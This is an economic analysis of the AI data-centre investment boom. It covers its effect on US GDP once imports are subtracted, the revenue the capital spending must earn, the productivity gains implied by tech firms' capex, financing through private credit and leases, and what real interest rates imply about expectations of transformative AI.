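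In the simulation, the rise in share prices matters about as much as the buildout because shareholders spend some of their gains. Knightley estimates a slightly larger effect, $144 billion of consumer spending a year or 0.44% of GDP, but attributes the entire $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets since late 2022 to AI, which is too much. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Two-fifths of Knightley's figure would be less than 0.2% of GDP.

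The model predicts that if the buildout ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would not be a recession, though Furman warns that this is only one model.

### The fall in other investment

Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Cost-adjusted spending on non-residential construction, excluding data centres and power, fell by 13% in a year, and factory construction fell by 22%. Data centres and information-processing hardware now attract more investment than housing (Ma, 2026, *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*).

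AI is probably crowding out some housing investment by raising interest rates, but the fall in other investment, worth 0.7% of GDP, has other causes too. Knightley points to the end of a wave of government-subsidised chip-factory construction, and Klein to a slowdown in warehouse building after the pandemic. If AI had caused the whole fall, the buildout might well have reduced GDP, since its American content is worth only about 0.3% of GDP.

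### Does AI spending supply most of US growth?

Furman also made the best-known claim about AI and growth. In 2025 he calculated that information-processing equipment and software, only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Many people who repeated the 92% figure left out his caveat, reported by Fortune (2025), that the economy would probably have grown even without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

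The 92% figure ignores imports and is a share of very low GDP growth. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second, for an average rate of 1.6%. Consumer spending contributed 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points in those quarters, or 66% of average growth. Consumer spending and technology together therefore accounted for 158% of growth, and other parts of GDP subtracted 58%.

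Later estimates subtract imports. The figures from Soto and colleagues appear in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

| Source | Period | Share of growth before subtracting imports | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's calculation in Fortune | First half of 2025 | 92% | not given |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | not given | about 20% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 56% | 35% |
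| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44% | 36% |

Even the 20% may be slightly too high, since the rounded quarterly figures in the paper give about 15%. The share varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Soto and colleagues estimate that in the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and only 0.14 points after.

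None of the estimates that subtract imports supports the claim that AI spending accounts for most of US growth. These estimates are probably still too high, because they include spending on all software and ordinary office computers.

Furman's simulation implies a much smaller share. If GDP grew by 2.4% a year from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026, it rose by about 5.5% in total. The buildout's 0.3% is about a twentieth of that, or a ninth if the stock-market effect is included. His figure is lower than Knightley's because he leaves out software, counts only spending above the earlier trend and lets interest rates respond. Knightley's "third" fairly describes which spending grew, but growth would not necessarily have been a third lower without AI.

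### Building and using

All these estimates measure demand, and the demand from a building project ends when the project does. In the server rack example, construction adds $1.24 million to GDP in one year. If nobody builds another data centre the next year, GDP falls back by $1.24 million. Building one every year keeps GDP higher but doesn't keep raising it. This is why the effect in Furman's simulation levels off at about 0.45% if the buildout stays at 1.6% of GDP.

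Van Nieuwerburgh projects AI investment of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. If 75% of that spending goes to imports, about $2.6 trillion would be American output, spread over eight years, so the 3.63% average doesn't mean GDP will grow 3.63 points faster.

The supply effect comes from using the finished data centres, and lasts as long as the equipment works and firms can use it productively. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year and Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points are estimates of this effect. Furman's simulation excludes it. He sees possible signs of higher productivity from AI, but calls them debatable and not large.

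Fiori and colleagues studied technological advances that required new equipment in the United States between 1993 and 2019. They estimated that after a typical advance, investment rose by about 2% in the first year, and output rose gradually by about half a percent as firms put the equipment to use. AI still seems to be at the building stage. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Lenzu, 2026) describes it as absorbing resources faster than it generates returns. Carollo and colleagues find that prices of memory chips and software have risen enough to push up overall US inflation.

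A forecast that adds the 0.6% demand effect to a productivity gain for 2035 treats a construction boom as permanent. Adding AI companies' revenue to their customers' productivity gains is also wrong. Suppose an accounting firm pays $30 for AI that does $100 worth of a worker's tasks, and the worker goes on to produce $100 of something else. If the firm's sales don't change, GDP rises by $100, not $130, because the $30 is an intermediate input.

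### The same server in three countries

One country's imports are another's exports, so the $3 million subtracted from American GDP in the first example is added to GDP elsewhere. In practice, some of it returns to the United States, because American companies design most AI chips. Suppose $1.4 million of the price pays for American design, $1.2 million for making the chips in Taiwan and $0.4 million for assembly in Mexico. Taiwan pays for the designs and sells the chips to Mexico, which sells the finished server to the United States. Amounts are again in millions of dollars.

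| Country | Investment | Exports | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.0 | 1.4 | −3.0 | 1.4 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 2.6 | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| Mexico | 0 | 3.0 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| World | 3.0 | 7.0 | −7.0 | 3.0 |

World GDP rises by exactly the price of the server. But if the United States counts its $3 million of investment, Taiwan its $2.6 million of exports and Mexico its $3 million of exports, the total is $8.6 million. National gains add up to the rise in world GDP only if every country subtracts its imports.

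Carpinelli and colleagues warn that US statistics may not fully record income such as the American $1.4 million as exports of services. Furman's simulation also appears to leave out such income, except where it raises share prices, so the buildout may have added somewhat more than 0.3% to American GDP.

Fiori and colleagues find that past US investment booms of this kind raised GDP by similar amounts in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico, and by less in Canada. Mexico and Taiwan each supply about a quarter of US imports of AI-related goods, according to Horwich's article on a study by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed. Some of these goods probably cross the US-Mexico border several times, which adds repeatedly to US and Mexican exports.

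*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) estimates that the US goods trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the AI boom. *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?* (di Giovanni, 2026) concludes that the boom has not substantially affected the trade balance. These findings can both be right because Waugh's estimate is an accounting exercise for AI-related trade, while the overall balance also reflects changes in other trade. Furman finds that the rest of the deficit shrank as the AI part grew.

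However, one published import figure is inconsistent with the deficit widening by nearly $200 billion. Horwich puts AI-related imports at $379 billion in 2025, 72.6% more than in 2023, which is an increase of only $159 billion. Axios reports from the same research that these goods made up 23% of all US imports. That would be over $700 billion, which would be consistent with the wider deficit.

Forecasts for different countries can also conflict. If American factories began making half of the high-tech equipment the US buys, the import share would fall from about 90% to 50%. US spending on the equipment would then have to rise by 80% just to keep foreign suppliers' sales unchanged.

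## The revenue the spending must earn

Building a data centre adds to GDP once. After that, the centre has to earn back its cost. A standard formula gives the amount:

required yearly earnings = value of the capital × (required return + depreciation rate)

The depreciation rate is the share of its value that the capital loses in a year. The sum in brackets is the user cost of capital, which was 11.5% without AI in the Anthropic Institute's model. Earnings here mean revenue minus running costs, such as electricity and staff. By definition, these earnings consist of depreciation and a return. The size of the return investors require is an assumption about their behaviour, and they may receive less than that.

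At a required return of 10%, $5 trillion of capital would have to earn the following amounts.

| What the $5 trillion consists of | Depreciation per year | User cost | Required yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets that never wear out | 0% | 10% | $500 billion |
| Buildings that last 20 years | 5% | 15% | $750 billion |
| Chips that last four years | 25% | 35% | $1,750 billion |
| A realistic mix | 18% | 28% | $1,390 billion |

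The mix follows the 2026 spending split in Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*: 65% on computing equipment, 30% on data centres and 5% on power. It assumes chips last four years, buildings 20 and power equipment 25.

Nobody knows how long the chips will earn money. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) gives a typical range of four to six years. It notes that rents for older Nvidia chips suggest five or six years or more, though perhaps only because computing is currently scarce. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate of about three years, whereas the big cloud companies write off the equipment over five or six.

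### Five years of spending

The table assumes that owners replace equipment as it wears out, which would cost $1.25 trillion a year for chips that last four years. Published forecasts instead add up several years of spending, and the chips bought in 2026 will have lost most of their value by 2030.

In Goldman Sachs' baseline, yearly spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2030, and totals $6.0 trillion over the five years. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects $5.5 trillion through 2030. S&P Global (2026) reports that stock analysts' forecasts for the largest cloud companies alone add up to $5.3 trillion by 2030. These totals are close enough that the choice between them hardly matters here.

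With the depreciation rates above, Goldman's $6.0 trillion leaves capital worth about $4.5 trillion at the end of 2030. That capital would have to earn $1.2 trillion a year, made up of $755 billion to cover depreciation and $450 billion for a 10% return.

How long the chips last makes little difference to this result. The required revenue is $1.3 trillion if they last three years and $1.1 trillion if they last six. The difference is small because short-lived chips have to earn more per dollar of value, but less of their value is left by 2030. Lee and Greenbaum call chip life the most influential variable because they ask how much companies must spend in total, including on replacements.

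### Why JPMorgan's $650 billion and Bain's $2 trillion differ

In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts wrote that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion in annual revenue "into perpetuity", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend, says $650 billion in annual revenue*. J.P. Morgan Asset Management equates this to $35 a month from every iPhone user.

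The bank earlier estimated the investment at $5.1 trillion, so $650 billion is 12.7% of it. A 10% return leaves 2.7% for depreciation and all running costs. Even if running costs were zero, the equipment would have to last more than 35 years. The $650 billion makes sense as roughly the profit after depreciation, but is far too low as a revenue target for a business that has to keep buying chips.

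*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consulting firm Bain, estimates that building enough data centres would take $500 billion a year. It considers a ratio of $1 of capital spending to $4 of revenue sustainable for cloud providers, which implies revenue of $2 trillion a year. That revenue has to pay for everything a cloud company does, including staff, electricity, research and taxes. The ratio also covers depreciation and profit, without a separate rate for either.

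A capex-to-revenue ratio of 25% is plausible for big technology companies. UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* puts the ratio at 20.8% for the four largest in the US and projects 27% by 2030. But these companies also sell advertising, software and groceries, which need less computing per dollar of sales, so using their ratio may overstate the revenue that spending on AI computing must earn.

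Bain calculated its other number, a shortfall of $800 billion, by assuming that companies would move all their in-house IT budgets to the cloud and reinvest their savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. This would raise $1.2 trillion, which is $800 billion less than $2 trillion. People often misread the shortfall as a revenue forecast. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025), for example, reported that AI companies' revenue would probably fall short by that amount.

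*AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026) uses a third method, doubling one year's data-centre spending of about $750 billion to allow for a 50% margin. Customers must then pay $1.5 trillion over the whole life of that year's equipment. If companies spent the same amount every year, the payments for overlapping generations of equipment would also total $1.5 trillion a year.

JPMorgan's $5.1 trillion is about $1 trillion a year, twice Bain's $500 billion. Putting the methods on one scale therefore makes the disagreement larger.

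| Method | Required per year, for each dollar of yearly capex | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $0.64 | a 10% return and very little else |
| User cost, realistic mix | $1.56 | a 10% return and depreciation |
| dcahn | $2.00 | the spending, plus an equal amount for margins |
| Bain | $4.00 | all of a cloud company's costs and profit |

Bain's revenue requirement is about six times JPMorgan's. Counting depreciation properly accounts for a factor of 2.4, and running costs account for a further factor of 2.6. The user-cost row assumes that spending has been level long enough for the capital stock to settle. While spending is still growing quickly, less capital is in place relative to current spending, so the requirement is lower. This is why Goldman's path requires only $1.2 trillion in revenue after a year of $1.6 trillion in spending.

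### Revenue so far

OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion of annualised revenue (a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year) by July 2026. Todd (2026) reports this figure in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. In *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year that month. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

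Total AI revenue is more than $100 billion, but adding up company figures counts some of it twice. Microsoft's AI business, for example, had annualised revenue of $37 billion in early 2026, and part of that came from OpenAI, which pays for computing with revenue from its own customers. Some returns, such as extra advertising sales from better targeting, don't appear as AI revenue.

The next table compares these amounts with a US economy of $33 trillion, of which workers earn 60%, or about $20 trillion. The last column uses a world GDP of $130 trillion in 2030, because UBS puts $1.3 trillion at about 1% of it. In the row for Goldman's path, half of revenue goes to running costs.

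| | Amount per year | Share of US GDP | Share of US wage bill | Share of world GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 | $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| JPMorgan | $650 billion | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Bain | $2.0 trillion | 6% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Goldman's spending path | $2.4 trillion | 7% | 12% | 1.8% |

These percentages only show scale, because much AI revenue is payment for intermediate inputs.

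To reach $650 billion by the end of 2030, the two companies' combined revenue would have to grow by 52% a year from its July level. Reaching $2 trillion would take growth of 95% a year, and $2.4 trillion just over 100%. Other companies will earn part of the total, so these two could grow somewhat more slowly. Growth of 52% would be a marked slowdown for this industry. Doubling every year until 2030 would be much harder, but the way the forecasts of $38 billion and $90 billion turned out is a reason not to call it impossible.

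But the revenue required has risen too. dcahn put it at $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. JPMorgan's midyear outlook for 2026 put the big cloud companies' capex at $650 billion, and by October four of them were planning $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). So revenue beating forecasts is weaker evidence that the investment will pay off than it first appears.

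### What the spending implies about productivity

One can also run the calculation backwards, using companies' spending to infer what they must believe if that spending makes sense. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) does this with the capex of five companies, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
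| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2026 forecast is already slightly low. It gives $690 billion for the four companies in Fitzgerald's count, about $40 billion less than they planned in October. The table also switches from financial years to calendar years for Microsoft and Oracle after 2025, so it omits about $70 billion they spent in the second half of 2025.

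In the model, firms add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover its user cost, here a 15% return plus 25% depreciation. If productivity in the AI sector doubles, the amount of capital worth owning doubles too. The growth of the capital stock therefore shows how much firms think productivity has risen.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the capital stock was then $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies spend $2,452 billion. The model treats this as one year of expansion to a new level, x times the old one, followed by three years of replacement:

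620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × x) = 2,452

The solution is x = 2.7, and the investment loses money if productivity rises by less than that. The required return of 15% cancels out because it is the same before and after.

A 2.7-fold rise in productivity is less extreme than it sounds, because the model scales its productivity measure so that capital grows in proportion to it. The equivalent rise in TFP within the sector is 1.9-fold. The result also depends heavily on spending in 2027, for which no company had published full-year guidance. If spending that year only matched 2026, the rise would be 2.4-fold. Wachter and Wachter get 2.2 when they assume that a third of the capital lasts 20 years and the rest five, but they prefer 2.7.

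### Growth and AI's share of output by 2030

The economists then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and a 50% chance of another in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the probabilities below are not estimates.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Gain in GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly investment afterwards |
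|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The AI sector starts at 3.1% of output, or about $870 billion. That is several times what anyone earned from AI before the boom, because the model calculates it from the five companies' entire capex in 2022, including Amazon's warehouses. The shares in the table are better read as the size of a group of computing-heavy businesses than as spending on AI models.

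In the moderate scenario, the current investment pays off, but yearly spending falls by 60% from its 2027 level because companies have all the capital they want and only replace it. This conflicts with Goldman's path, in which spending reaches $1.6 trillion in 2030. In the model, spending at that rate is rational only if at least one more jump occurs or companies think one is likely. Anyone who accepts the analysts' capex forecasts for 2030 therefore can't pair them with the 5% gain as a growth forecast.

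### Overbuilding and races

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that investment reveals what managers believe, and that managers can be wrong. Telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers wanted. If AI turns out to be less useful than managers think, companies will stop investing, and the GDP gains in the table will shrink.

Firms in a race could invest too much even if every manager is right about the technology. When the winner takes most of the market, each firm invests as though it might win, and together they build more than the market can use. The economists test this by treating each company as the only survivor. The implied productivity gains are 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle.

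Wachter and Wachter conclude that the implied gain is high even when calculated for each company separately. This doesn't really answer the objection. Each company's spending could be justified if that company won, but they can't all win, so much of the total capital would be wasted. Oracle's figure also mostly reflects how little it spent in 2022. Wachter and Wachter concede that GDP would grow less if some of the firms failed. They add that companies could also err by investing too little, if their managers are cautious or they are protecting a monopoly.

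### High spending with low productivity gains

Suppose Acemoglu is right that AI raises total factor productivity by only 0.66% in ten years. In a $33 trillion economy, that is worth about $220 billion a year. If the same percentage applied worldwide, the gain in 2030 would be at most $860 billion, even if the full ten-year effect had arrived by then.

AI companies would have to earn $1.2 trillion to make a 10% return on the spending Goldman projects. Even if customers paid them every dollar they saved by using AI, and running the data centres cost nothing, the companies would earn $860 billion, enough to cover depreciation and leave a return of 2.3%. High capital spending, a 10% return, a small productivity gain and customers who pay only out of that gain therefore cannot all hold at once, but any three of them can.

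Goldman Sachs has made the opposite case. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the bank's estimate that AI productivity gains in the US would create capital revenue with a present value of $8 trillion, with a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Goldman's later baseline for world spending from 2026 to 2031 is $7.6 trillion, or $5.8 trillion if discounted at 10% a year. The central revenue estimate still exceeds that spending, but the low estimate no longer does. Goldman's productivity forecast is about fifteen times Acemoglu's. If the $8 trillion depends on that forecast and is scaled down in proportion to match Acemoglu's, it becomes roughly $0.5 trillion, which is less than the amount that four companies together are spending in 2026 alone.

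### Investors lose money

The simplest way to reconcile high spending with low productivity is to drop the assumption of a 10% return. S&P Global describes a typical investment cycle in which companies keep building until new projects earn less than their financing costs, and then cut back for several years.

Overbuilding can still leave something useful behind. The US eventually abandoned about 63% of its peak railway mileage, but only decades after the boom, and GDP per head nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. The railway example is less reassuring for AI because about two-thirds of AI spending goes into equipment that may be obsolete within four to six years.

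### Foreigners pay

American companies could earn much of the $1.2 trillion abroad. If US customers paid a quarter of it, in line with the country's share of world output, they would spend $300 billion, or 0.9% of US GDP.

The other $900 billion would mostly be US exports, unless foreign subsidiaries and data centres earned it. That is eleven times what the US earned from exports of all computer services in late 2025. Such exports would count towards American GDP, so anyone who relies on them can't also forecast that AI will barely affect GDP, unless other production shrinks. The world as a whole can't export, so if productivity gains are small everywhere, selling abroad only changes whose savings pay for the data centres.

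### AI replaces wages and other purchases

Customers can also pay for AI with money they now spend on something else. A firm that replaces $100 of wages with $73 of AI saves $27, but the AI company receives $73. AI revenue can therefore be much larger than the productivity gain.

Acemoglu's inputs allow for this. The tasks that AI affects in his estimate account for about $810 billion a year in wages, or 4% of the US wage bill. If AI did all those tasks and firms still saved 27% of the wages, they would pay AI companies $590 billion a year. The same calculation for the world in 2030 gives $2.3 trillion, which is close to the revenue that Goldman's path requires.

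This is the most convincing way to combine high revenue with low growth, but it changes the forecast for workers. The 27% saving comes from experiments in which people kept their jobs and worked faster. In this case, machines do the whole task, and output falls unless the displaced workers find other jobs of equal value. The income from those tasks goes to the owners of data centres instead of to workers. Someone who expects AI investment to pay off and growth to stay low should therefore also expect labour's share of income to fall.

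Software budgets alone are probably too small to supply the required revenue. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that large firms spend $1,000 to $3,500 per employee on software each year. At that rate, software spending for all 163 million employed Americans would total $160 billion to $570 billion a year, and AI would earn that much only if it took the whole budget.

Wachter and Wachter's growth figures also depend on how much existing production AI replaces. The 5% gain in their moderate scenario assumes it replaces none, because they hold output outside the AI sector constant. Acemoglu's estimate comes to roughly 1% of GDP once extra capital is included. For the moderate scenario to match that, about four-fifths of the AI sector's additional output would have to replace existing production.

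## Saving, finance and interest rates

Investors pay for a data centre before it earns any revenue. The money has to come from saving, which is income that somebody doesn't spend on consumption. The national accounts connect saving and investment:

private investment = private saving − government deficit + capital from abroad

This is Kalecki's equation rearranged, so it always holds. Private saving includes the profits that companies keep. Capital from abroad equals the trade deficit, apart from interest and other cross-border income, because a country that buys more from foreigners than it sells has to borrow or sell assets to cover the difference.

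### What has to adjust

In Wachter and Wachter's comparison, the capital expenditure of the five biggest spenders rises from 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 to 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. These ratios overstate spending in the US because the companies spend part of the money abroad, but an increase of 2% to 3% of GDP is a reasonable size to test. In a $33 trillion economy, 2.5% is $825 billion a year. The table shows how much each item would have to change if it alone adjusted and total output stayed the same.

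| What adjusts | Required change |
|---|---|
| Household consumption, about two-thirds of GDP | falls by nearly 4% |
| Other private investment, 16.1% of GDP | falls by about 16% |
| Government deficit | shrinks by $825 billion |
| Trade deficit | grows by $825 billion |

Economic growth makes the adjustment easier. If GDP grows by 2.4% a year for two years and only consumption adjusts, consumption still rises by about 1% over that period, instead of 5%. A forecast of booming AI investment contradicts a forecast of strong consumer spending only if other investment, the government deficit and the trade balance are all assumed to stay the same.

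So far, the adjustment to higher AI investment seems to have been mostly domestic. Furman put the extra AI investment at 1.3% of GDP, and other private investment has fallen by 0.7% of GDP. If the trade balance has hardly changed, as di Giovanni concluded, the remaining 0.6% must have come from higher private saving or a smaller government deficit. This split is rough because the two figures have different starting points.

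Economies have absorbed investment booms of this size before. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft projects an AI buildout worth 2.8% of US GDP a year for eight years, below the 3.63% in another version of the paper. American railway investment averaged 2.4% of GDP for 25 years. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), puts the AI boom at about 1% of GDP because it measures the increase up to mid-2025. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times that size.

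The world as a whole can't import capital, so it has to fund AI investment from its own saving. Goldman's projected $1.6 trillion of AI spending in 2030 is only about 1.2% of world GDP. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario requires about $18 trillion of extra capital a year, which is 14% of world GDP in 2030 and a larger share in earlier years. The Institute's model doesn't test whether people would save that much.

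### Who supplies the money

The largest technology companies used to pay for investment out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, and they had less debt than other firms. Aldasoro and colleagues find that these companies' capital expenditure has recently exceeded their free cash flow, the operating cash flow left after that expenditure. This means that capital expenditure takes more than half of their operating cash flow.

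Outside investors increasingly supply the rest. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centres for the big cloud companies will require $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside. About $1.15 trillion would be debt:

- $800 billion of private credit, which is lending by specialised funds instead of banks
- $200 billion of corporate debt
- $150 billion of structured finance, in which investors buy claims on a data centre's income

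If all the debt comes from outside, outsiders must also put in at least $300 billion as shareholders.

Morgan Stanley's four-year total of $2.9 trillion already looks too low. The capital expenditure in Wachter and Wachter's table, some of which is unrelated to AI, adds up to $2.2 trillion for 2025 to 2027 alone. Spending would have to fall from $1.09 trillion in 2027 to less than $700 billion in 2028 to match Morgan Stanley's total. If spending stayed at its 2027 level, the four-year total would be $3.3 trillion. Outsiders would then have to supply almost $1.9 trillion, unless the companies contributed more than half of Morgan Stanley's original total.

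Private credit is the part of this plan that most needs checking. The funds manage about $2.2 trillion, so Morgan Stanley's $800 billion is more than a third of their assets. Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS count just over $200 billion of outstanding loans to AI-related companies and expect $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The funds made a little over $40 billion of such loans in 2025, whereas Morgan Stanley's figure requires an average of $200 billion a year. The average loan lasts 4.7 years, so most of the $800 billion would still be outstanding in early 2030, and the two projections conflict. A difference in definitions could reconcile them, because Aldasoro and colleagues count loans to companies in three technology categories, which may leave out loans to a separate company that owns a single data centre.

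Meta's Hyperion data centre belongs to such a company. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the data centre costs about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the equity to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion at 6.58% interest. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under five successive four-year leases. If it leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet, though Meta is certain to owe one or the other. The arrangement costs over $5 billion more in interest than ordinary Meta bonds probably would have.

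Moody's, a credit rating agency, counts $970 billion of lease commitments among the big cloud companies, $660 billion of them off their balance sheets. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. But a lease is not an extra source of saving, because the landlord still has to finance the building. Adding lease commitments to the landlords' borrowing therefore counts the same data centre twice.

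Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS also see a mismatch between lenders and shareholders. Private credit funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge other borrowers. Yet share prices imply that AI companies will earn exceptional profits. The economists conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders expect too much. The loan rates and share prices are in tension but could both be right, because a lender gets the same interest however well the borrower does. An AI company could have an ordinary chance of bankruptcy and a small chance of enormous profits.

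### Why expected growth raises interest rates

The saving identity doesn't explain what persuades people to save more. The standard account is the Euler equation, which describes a household that is content with how much it saves:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is impatience, and g is the expected growth of the household's consumption. The exponent γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and would like to borrow. They can't all borrow, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. This relationship is an assumption about behaviour, unlike the saving identity.

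With impatience of 2% a year, the equation gives these real interest rates:

| γ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 34.9% |

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) applies a similar equation to growth of 30% a year and gets an interest rate of about 35%. The formula above gives 33% when γ is 1.

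In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in the year before 2030, but capital earns only 8.3% after depreciation, compared with 6.5% without AI. For growth to rise from 2% to 15% while the return rises by 1.8 percentage points, γ would have to be about 0.14. A household that doubled its consumption would then value an extra dollar only 9% less than before, which is hard to believe. With γ at 1, the return would have to be about 20%. Even when Korinek and colleagues assume capital is much scarcer, with a supply elasticity of 1, the return reaches only 10.3%.

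The economists acknowledge the problem in a footnote. Their model has no Euler equation, and they write that adding one, as they plan to do in a later version, "could raise the return to capital substantially". A higher return would also lower their wage forecasts, since workers in the model earn less when capital is more expensive. Foreign savers could hold the return down if they didn't expect to become much richer themselves, but they would then have to supply much of the $18 trillion a year.

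### Do bond prices reveal what investors expect?

If investors expected such growth, long-term interest rates should already be high. The US government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded 2.7% in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates can be used to forecast transformative AI, which they define as AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Both prospects should raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. Share prices are a worse guide, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, while the risk of extinction lowers share prices.

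The economists tested the link using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The bond data begin in 1985 at the earliest and the periods overlap, so there are few independent observations, and none includes growth near 30%.

In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in that time or markets are badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) likewise cited the 30-year real rate, then 1.6%, as evidence against early artificial general intelligence. But "unlikely" can still mean a sizeable chance. Suppose people expect growth of 2% for twenty years, followed by a decade of either 2% or 30%. With γ at 1 and impatience at 2%, the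 30-year real yield depends on the chance they give to the fast decade:

| Chance of the fast decade | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year real yield | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

After the fast decade, people would be about 20 times richer and would hardly care about the bond's payment. If the boom never came, they would value the payment as much as before, and this possibility keeps the bond's price up. A 20% chance of extinction before the bond matures would raise the yield by about as much as a 20% chance of the boom. Low yields are good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but poor evidence of whether they give it a 5% or 20% chance. Ten-year bonds are a better test of forecasts that put the boom within a few years, because a 20% chance of it could add more than 2 percentage points to the bonds' yield.

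The formula gives 4.0% even with no chance of a boom, well above the actual 2.7%, so changes in yields are more informative than their level. If AI alone had caused the 30-year yield to rise by 1.1 percentage points between May 2023 and May 2026, the same calculation would put the chance of the fast decade at about 30%. But government borrowing and central bank policy also affect yields, so AI is surely not the only cause.

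Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model of risk. They assume a 4% chance each year of another AI productivity boom after 2030. If AI already dominated the economy, each boom would nearly double consumption, adding 3.7 percentage points a year to expected growth. Yet if investors have a moderately strong dislike of risk, the safe interest rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%, while the extra return they demand for holding risky assets rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If AI is only 8% of the economy, both figures barely change.

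In this model, the total return on risky assets still rises by about 3.7 points, the same increase as in expected growth. Risk can therefore explain why safe bonds yield so little, but it can't justify the 8.3% return in the extreme scenario, because that is a return on risky capital.

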